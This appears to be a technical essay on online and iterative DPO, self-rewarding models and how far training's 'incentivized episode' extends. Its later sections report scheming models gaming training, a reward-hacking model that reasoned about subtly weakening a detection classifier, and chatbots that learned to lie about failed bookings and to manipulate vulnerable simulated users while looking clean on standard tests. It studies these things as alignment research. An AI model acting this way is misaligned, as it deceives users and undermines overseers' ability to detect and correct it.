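The word "offline" also causes confusion. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls a method offline if it doesn't ask people, or whatever stands in for them, for new labels during training. By that definition, PPO with a frozen reward model is offline, even though the policy generates new responses throughout. Here, "offline" keeps its stricter meaning because the incentivized episode depends on whether a judge of any kind evaluates the model's new responses.

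### Iterative DPO with an outside judge

The algorithm that Xiong and colleagues propose alternates between training and collecting data.

1. Train the model with DPO on all the pairs collected so far.
2. Sample one response to each new prompt from this model, and a second response from another policy.
3. Have a judge choose between the two.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones and start the next round.

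At the end, the developer keeps the best model from any round, as measured on validation data.

The second policy is meant to make the comparisons informative. If the stored data already covers a wide range of responses, the starting model can serve as the second policy, and each pair then compares a response from the current model with one from the starting model. Otherwise, the theory calls for a policy that differs from the current one where the judge's preferences are least certain. Developers can't calculate this policy exactly for a large network, so they use substitutes such as an earlier checkpoint, a different sampling temperature, or the best of several responses from the current model.

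Xiong and colleagues use the starting model as the reference model in every round. Another version of iterative DPO, which they discuss, uses the previous round's model instead. This makes a large difference. Suppose each round reaches the exact optimum for the same reward $r$. With a new reference model every round, the policy after $T$ rounds is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x, y)/\beta}$$

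where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, one round multiplies the odds of the better response by about 20, and three rounds multiply them by about 8,100. With a fixed reference model, the factor is still 20 after three rounds. Replacing the reference model therefore weakens the penalty a little more each time, and the training comes to resemble reinforcement learning with no penalty at all.

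### A model that judges itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the outside judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring responses. The resulting model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times from 0 to 5. The response with the highest average score became the preferred one and the response with the lowest became the rejected one, unless the two were tied.

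The first round of DPO used 3,964 such pairs, and the second used 6,942 pairs that the model from the first round wrote and scored. The paper counts the initial fine-tuning as the first of three iterations. GPT-4 preferred the second model to the first on 55.5% of test prompts and the first to the second on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The third model beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. Mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve, which led Yuan and colleagues to suggest that the method mostly helps a model use what it already knows.

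A more recent analysis, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), studies a simpler kind of self-judging. A response's reward is its log-probability under the current model, which also serves as the reference model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the exact optimum for one round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, every round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. A response that starts at 60%, against 40% for the only alternative, rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Each round makes the more probable response even more probable, without any outside check on whether it is correct. This could help if the model's most probable answers tend to be its best ones, but would otherwise entrench its mistakes.

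### A judge at every update

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues (2024) shortened the round to a single update. The current model writes two responses to a prompt, a separate language model picks the better one, and DPO updates the parameters from that pair. The updated model then writes the next pair. Developers can steer the training by changing the judging model's instructions, for instance to favor shorter answers.

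Suppose two runs start with the same model, prompts and random seed, but the judge's instructions differ. Both models write the same first pair of responses. If one judge prefers the longer response and the other prefers the shorter one, the two updates point in opposite directions.

### What sampling and judging restore

In the two-worlds test, where a recommended command deletes the user's photos in only one world, online DPO behaves like PPO. The judgment comes after the response and depends on it, so the incentivized episode runs from the response to the judgment. The episode includes the loss of the photos only if the judge runs the command and checks the disk before judging.

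An episode's length depends on when the labeler judges the responses, not on when the developer updates the model. In iterative DPO, the developer may wait until the end of the round to train on a pair, but by then the label is settled. Xiong and colleagues report that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 collected new preferences about once a week, using fresh versions of their models. If a labeler reads one response on Monday and compares it with another on Friday, the episode can last four days, and it includes anything the first response caused in between that changed the labeler's mind.

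A self-judging model produces both responses and scores, and the scores decide which responses become preferred and rejected. But in the procedure that Yuan and colleagues used, the preference pairs contained only answers to instructions, so the loss never made a score more or less probable because of the pair it had produced. The model's judging still improved, presumably because answering and judging draw on the same abilities. In Meta-Rewarding, a later method that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* summarizes, the model also judges its own judgments, and iterative DPO trains it on both answering and judging. Each judgment then has its own incentivized episode, which ends when the model assesses that judgment.

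When DPO samples from the model again during training, a model that aims to win comparisons can affect whether it wins. Under offline DPO, such a goal could only be about what a labeler would have liked. A schemer also again has a reason to behave well during training, and must do so in every round rather than only while writing the initial pairs.

### The gradient term that online DPO leaves out

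The usual online update computes the DPO gradient as if the new pair had come from a file. It therefore ignores the fact that changing the parameters also changes which pairs the model writes. To include that effect, let $\ell_\theta(x, y_1, y_2)$ be the DPO loss for two responses, averaged over the labels the judge might give. If the model writes both responses, the expected loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell_\theta(x, y_1, y_2)\big]$$

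The parameters appear twice, in the loss and in the distribution of the responses. By the product rule, the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\theta \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Online DPO normally keeps the first term and drops the second. The second term would lower the probability of responses that tend to appear in high-loss pairs. Loss is high when the implicit reward predicts a pair's label badly, so the second term would train the model to generate pairs whose labels are easy to predict.

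A small example shows why that would be a bad lesson. A prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. The RLHF objective is then highest when the model answers A 90% of the time.

If the model samples the same response twice, the implicit rewards are equal and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for any parameters. A pair with one A and one B usually has a lower loss, because the model can learn which one wins. So the model can reduce its average loss by producing more mixed pairs, which requires it to keep sampling B.

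| Share of A | Chance of a mixed pair | Loss on a mixed pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.398 | 0.582 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.325 | 0.627 |

The average loss is lowest when the model gives the better response about 75% of the time, because bad answers make the comparisons easier. Following the full gradient would lead the model to that point. The usual update stops at 90%, where the model's predictions match the judge's choices, even though the average loss is higher.

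(If the developer discards pairs of identical responses and averages over the rest, this particular incentive disappears. With more than two responses, the model could still favor combinations that are easy to tell apart.)

Leaving the term out is therefore sensible, and standard software does so by default because it treats sampled text as fixed data. Dropping it doesn't make the incentivized episode empty again, because the judge's decision still determines the direction of the first term.

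### Changing the data without getting credit for it

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) provides general terms for this difference. A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The data then depends on the model, so there are two natural ways to define a good model. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data it causes, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss of all models when each is tested on the data it causes.

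In the example with A and B, the stable model answers A 90% of the time and the optimal model about 75%. Training on new data while treating it as fixed leads toward the stable model, if it converges at all, while training that accounts for how updating the model changes the data leads toward the optimal one.

This also clears up a problem with the causal definition of the incentivized episode. Under iterative DPO, a first-round response changes the parameters, which changes the second round's responses and therefore its gradients. If every causal effect on a gradient counted, the episode would last until the end of training. But the second round's gradients adjust the model according to how that round's responses compared with one another, and they give the first response no credit for leading to easier or better data. Carlsmith's rough idea of the episode, as the period training punishes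 a model for not optimizing, requires this credit as well as a causal effect.

### How this compares with a policy gradient

Online DPO can still be written in the form of a policy gradient. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to another response from the current model, and let $\hat{w}_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the implicit reward predicts for the same event. The average update direction is then

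$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta\big] = 2\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(w(y) - \hat{w}_\theta(y)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

A response becomes more probable if it wins more often than the model's implicit reward predicts. At the first update, the predicted rate is one half for every response, which gives the earlier formula for pairs sampled from the starting checkpoint. Online DPO keeps this form for the whole run.

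In the example, response A starts with a win rate of 70% against the model's own samples, counting a tie with another A as half a win. The implicit reward predicts 50%, a difference of 20 points. When the model gives A 80% of the time, the win rate is 58% and the prediction is 56%, a difference of 2 points. At 90%, the difference is zero and the updates cancel on average.

An ordinary policy gradient with the win rate as its reward and no penalty would continue until the model always answered A. RLHF prevents this with the KL penalty, and online DPO prevents it with the predicted win rate, which rises as the model favors A more than the reference model does.

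Both methods assign credit over a single response. The judge's decision on a response affects the probability of all the tokens in it, and the formula does not include what happens to later responses. To assign credit over a longer period, the developer has to show the judge more, for instance by continuing each conversation to its end before scoring it, as REFUEL does.

### One point today or ten for tomorrow

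A prisoner's dilemma played across days is a good test of whether training gives credit for later data. Each day, the agent either takes +1 for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent. In a DPO version, the model writes two responses each day, "take" or "give", and the judge prefers whichever earns more that day. One of the two, chosen at random, takes effect.

Today's responses earn 10 for giving and 11 for taking if yesterday's agent gave, and 0 and 1 if it took. Taking earns one more point in both cases. The ten points from yesterday's giving are in both scores, so they cancel, as the partition function did in the derivation of DPO.

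With fixed pairs, the model plays no days during training, but it learns to take because taking won many of the comparisons in the dataset. With iterative DPO, the model plays through many days in each round, taking wins every mixed comparison, and the next model takes more often. A model that gives half the time earns 5.5 points a day on average, and one that always takes earns 1. The daily reward therefore falls from round to round, even though every update makes the model better at winning comparisons. Sampling a new pair before every update has the same result.

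The outcome therefore depends on when the judge scores the responses, not on the resampling schedule. Suppose the judge lets each response take effect in a separate copy of the game, waits a day, and adds up the rewards from both days. If the next day's choice is the same in both copies, giving on the first day wins by 9 points, and the model learns to give under all three schedules. With fixed pairs, the incentivized episode is still empty because the current model didn't produce the days in the data, but with the other two schedules it extends into the second day.

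In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith offers an explanation for why policy gradients learn to take, but has some doubts about it. The explanation is that policy gradients reinforce the better action on a given day, not whatever policy led to a good day. But if the agent can't tell whether yesterday's agent gave, it might expect 5 points for giving and 6 for taking. On a good day it gets 10 or 11, far more than it expected, and the update strengthens whatever it just did. This might reward a policy for causing good days.

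The ten-point bonus doesn't change the gradient on average, provided today's choice is independent of yesterday's once the policy is fixed. The bonus then falls on giving and taking in proportion to how often the policy chooses each, so the extra terms in the gradient add up to zero. With a policy gradient, these terms cancel only on average over many days, while in the DPO version the bonus cancels within each pair.

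Without pairs, the bonus may not cancel at all. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of days from two versions of a model, each playing only against its own past. One version gives 90% of the time and the other gives 10%. Most days of giving then come from the first version, which usually starts the day with a gift from its past self.

| | Share of days that began with a gift | Average reward |
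|---|---|---|
| Days when the agent gave | 82% | 8.2 |
| Days when the agent took | 18% | 2.8 |

A method that labels high-scoring days desirable and low-scoring days undesirable, then trains on them separately, would favor giving, even though comparing two responses on the same day would favor taking. KTO doesn't require pairs, so it can have this problem, but DPO on matched pairs avoids it.

### What happened when researchers ran the dilemma

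Krueger and colleagues used smaller payoffs than those in Carlsmith's version. If the agent cooperated on the previous step, it now earns ½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If it defected, it earns −½ for defecting and −1 for cooperating. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. They set every algorithm to maximize only the current step's reward, so learning to cooperate counted as a failure.

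The simple policy gradient almost always learned to defect. Q-learning learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the pattern persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. But the researchers had given each agent one artificial memory of being punished for defecting and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this kind of starting point, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that a cooperative equilibrium can survive, but it doesn't show that Q-learning is likely to find one.

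Population-based training, which replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, often led to cooperation when the population was large and copying was frequent, even though each learner used the same policy gradient that led to defection when used alone. One reason is that copying after several steps rewards a learner for what it did several steps ago. That reason doesn't apply when copying happens after every step, but learners also cooperated in that case. The researchers suspect that a correlation like the one in the pooled data explains this. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its current score is high.

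They tested the first explanation by replacing the copying with a second policy gradient, which adjusted the learners according to their total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits another learner and gains no advantage itself. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still occurred up to 20% of the time in small populations with copying at every step.

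A company could recreate these conditions with online DPO. Suppose it runs twenty versions of a chatbot, each with its own users, ranks them by user satisfaction every month, and replaces the bottom four with copies of the top four. A version that had made its users easier to please would be more likely to be copied, even if no DPO update had reinforced that behavior. Moving users between versions would weaken the effect. Choosing the best of three rounds on a fixed set of validation prompts is much safer, since the earlier rounds can't make those prompts easier.

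Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices change what users like and which users return. Users drifted even under ordinary training, so a learner can change its data considerably without any incentive to do so. Adding population-based training made the drift faster and larger. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training increased drift only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit their effect on users. Context swapping didn't help in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the groups of users became so different that the best recommendations for one group no longer suited another.

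### Could a response still aim at later rounds?

A model can aim for its response to affect later rounds even if training doesn't credit the response for that effect. The forum post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* argues that models that come to seek reward may, by default, pursue it beyond the current episode. A model might represent itself as the weights shared by all its conversations, so that reward in any of them would count as its own.

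The post's evidence includes a model that researchers had trained to exploit flawed rewards. When asked to write instructions for a classifier that detects such behavior, the model reasoned about how to make the classifier subtly weaker, even though the classifier wouldn't apply to its current episode. The post calls this evidence limited because the researchers built the model to behave badly.

Iterative DPO would give such a model several opportunities. A self-judging model could give high scores to responses with a trait it wanted to keep, and the next model would then have more of that trait. A model talking to the same labelers every week could try to change their standards. Once the model has the motive, either plan could work without the gradient rewarding it. The gradient affects whether the motive arises, and would work against the motive if the plan made the model lose comparisons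 in the current round.

### Does new text make DPO better?

Developers resample because it tends to produce better models. Xiong and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and prompts from a public dataset of helpful conversations. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labeled the pairs in place of humans and also graded the results. Offline DPO used about 77,000 labeled pairs. Iterative DPO used the same total, with 25,000 stored pairs and 52,000 collected over three rounds.

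They also included two methods that received no new labels from the large reward model. Both instead used a reward model trained on the stored pairs to select and label new text. RSO (rejection sampling optimization) tries to pick responses from the starting model that resemble what the best policy would write. Multi-step RSO moves toward that policy in stages, with new samples at each stage.

| Method | Average reward | Wins against offline DPO |
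|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | Not reported |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 50% |
| RSO | 2.25 | 54% |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 63% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 67% |

Multi-step RSO achieved most of the improvement without new labels from the judge that graded the results. This suggests that the source of the text mattered more than the source of the judgments, which is consistent with the REFUEL experiments on conversations.

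The same judge supplied the labels and graded the responses, which favors the method trained on its latest labels. With GPT-4 as an independent judge on 100 prompts, iterative DPO won 42 comparisons with offline DPO, lost 13 and tied 45. Its average response length rose from 161 to 243 to 263 over the three rounds, compared with 241 for offline DPO, so length may explain part of the gain. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had a 30.5% win rate against a version of GPT-4 after three rounds of training, but 24.2% after correcting for length.

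*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also found that online methods did better than offline ones at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and that larger policy networks didn't close the gap. Models trained offline were better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones but worse at writing responses, much like the model that recognized valid routes almost perfectly but couldn't write any.

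It may not be necessary to resample at every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) compared offline, semi-online and online training on mathematics with checkable answers and on general instructions. Semi-online and online DPO performed about equally well, and both were far better than offline DPO. They also matched GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Resampling less often is convenient for developers because generating text in larger batches is easier. It makes little difference to the incentivized episode, since a response from a slightly older copy of the model still gets credit based on how the judge rated it.

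### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Feedback that improves a model's responses can also teach it to exploit the people who give that feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They used KTO rather than DPO because real users tend to give one response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing two.

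In each round, the current model held conversations with the simulated users, who rated its messages. The researchers selected the conversations with the highest and lowest total ratings, usually the top and bottom sixteenth, and made one pass of KTO over the selected replies. The updated model then held the next round of conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, so the number of rounds varied, but harmful behavior appeared within the first few.

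The starting model, Llama 3 8B, had already been through safety training and behaved almost entirely well in three of the four settings.

- In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use, theft or violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, heard less about the risks.
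- Its agreement with users' political opinions became stronger, even when those opinions were extreme.

The third setting shows how far an incentivized episode can reach. The user first asked for advice, then acted on it, and then rated the rest of the conversation. The simulated users who chose the harmful option had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards. Because training used the total rating for the conversation, the first message got credit for what the user did next. (The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.)

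The model could also learn which users to exploit. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with the others. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it looked no worse than before training.

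Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behavior, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training was often more effective. But in the booking setting, the trained model then discouraged the user from booking instead of lying, which is harder to detect.

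DPO would probably learn the same lie if the model wrote both an honest report of the failed booking and a false confirmation, and the user preferred the confirmation. Williams and colleagues argue that the flawed feedback caused the behavior, not KTO, and they got similar results in an earlier version of their experiments that fine-tuned on the highest-rated conversations. Offline DPO would have needed a stored response with the lie, but in these experiments the model found it through random sampling, and later rounds reinforced it.

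The manipulation also stayed within single conversations, most of them one or two turns long. Another model had written the opening situations in advance, so the chatbot couldn't make a user easier to please in the next round. Experiments with up to ten turns were too unstable to show much. The study therefore demonstrates what iterative training can do when the incentivized episode is short. Its users were also simulated, and their ratings may be easier to exploit than those of real people.

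Optimizing for a judge's approval can sometimes help the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used several rounds of a modified DPO to train Llama 3 8B to convince a judge in debates against itself. The modified loss used how confident the judge was, not only which side it favored. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out a lie, whereas the booking assistant's user had nobody to tell them that the booking had failed.
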